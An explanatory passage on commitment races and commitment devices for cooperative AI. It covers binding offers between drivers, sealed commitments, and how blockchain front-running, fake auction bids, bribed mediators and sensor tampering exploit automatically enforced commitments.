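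Another rule lets the drivers improve on this result. At 37 seconds, Bob offers the other driver a deal: both stop, and he publicly calls her the braver driver and pays her 1. She would get 11 and he would get −1. His offer becomes binding after her deadline, so she needs his permission to make her decision depend on it. He gives it, she agrees to withdraw her commitment if he keeps his offer, and both stop. She could also have refused the permission, since her advantage comes from being unable to respond to Bob.

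The protocol prevents accidental crashes, but the first to commit still gets the better result, so agents will race to be first. They may also find ways around the secrecy. Bob could publicly announce that he won't withdraw, then pay a reliable third party to seal and submit that decision for him. Since Bob can't open the seal early and the third party won't, nobody can cancel his commitment by proving what the seal contains, but Alice may believe him anyway. He might also commit outside the system, or refuse to withdraw now to look ruthless in later games.

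Logical commitments avoid the delay altogether, because an updateless agent doesn't have to register anything.

### How people exploit real commitment systems

People already use systems that enforce commitments automatically. On a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, traders submit programs that will carry out a transaction under stated conditions. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how others exploit these commitments. Whoever decides the order of the transactions can see them first, simulate their effects, and insert a transaction just before or after someone else's.

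Suppose a trader commits to buying a coin for any price up to $105 when the market price is $100. Someone who sees the order first can buy the coin for $100 and sell it to the trader for $105. The system enforces the trader's commitment perfectly, and that person gains $5 by knowing how the trader will respond. An auctioneer can similarly exploit the highest bidder when the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the top bids are $100 and $60, the auctioneer can add a fake bid of $99 and make the winner pay $39 more.

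A mediator who helps players coordinate can be dishonest too. In one example, two drivers at a crossing follow random signals that tell each to go fast, be cautious or stop. Each driver's payoff averages about 4.3. If one driver bribes the mediator to let him go fast while the other stops, he gets 7 and the other gets 2. Nobody can prove from one such signal that it wasn't random.

Letting the cars read each other's programs doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the signal tells one car to be cautious and the other to stop, which gives the first car's owner a payoff of 6. If the owner alters the car's sensors so that it reads "cautious" as "fast", he gets 7, even though both cars run the programs they promised to run. A commitment that depends on information is therefore unreliable if someone can tamper with that information. An agent might also win a commitment race by flooding the network so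 that only its commitment reaches the mediator.

Systems can catch and punish cheats after the fact, but this fails when cheating occasionally pays far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss. Cryptographic proofs can instead guarantee in advance that a program ran as promised. In 2023, these proofs slowed a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 10 to 20.

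Cryptography can also hide a trader's order until it is too late for anyone to trade ahead of it. This helps an agent less if its rivals can work out its policy without seeing the order.
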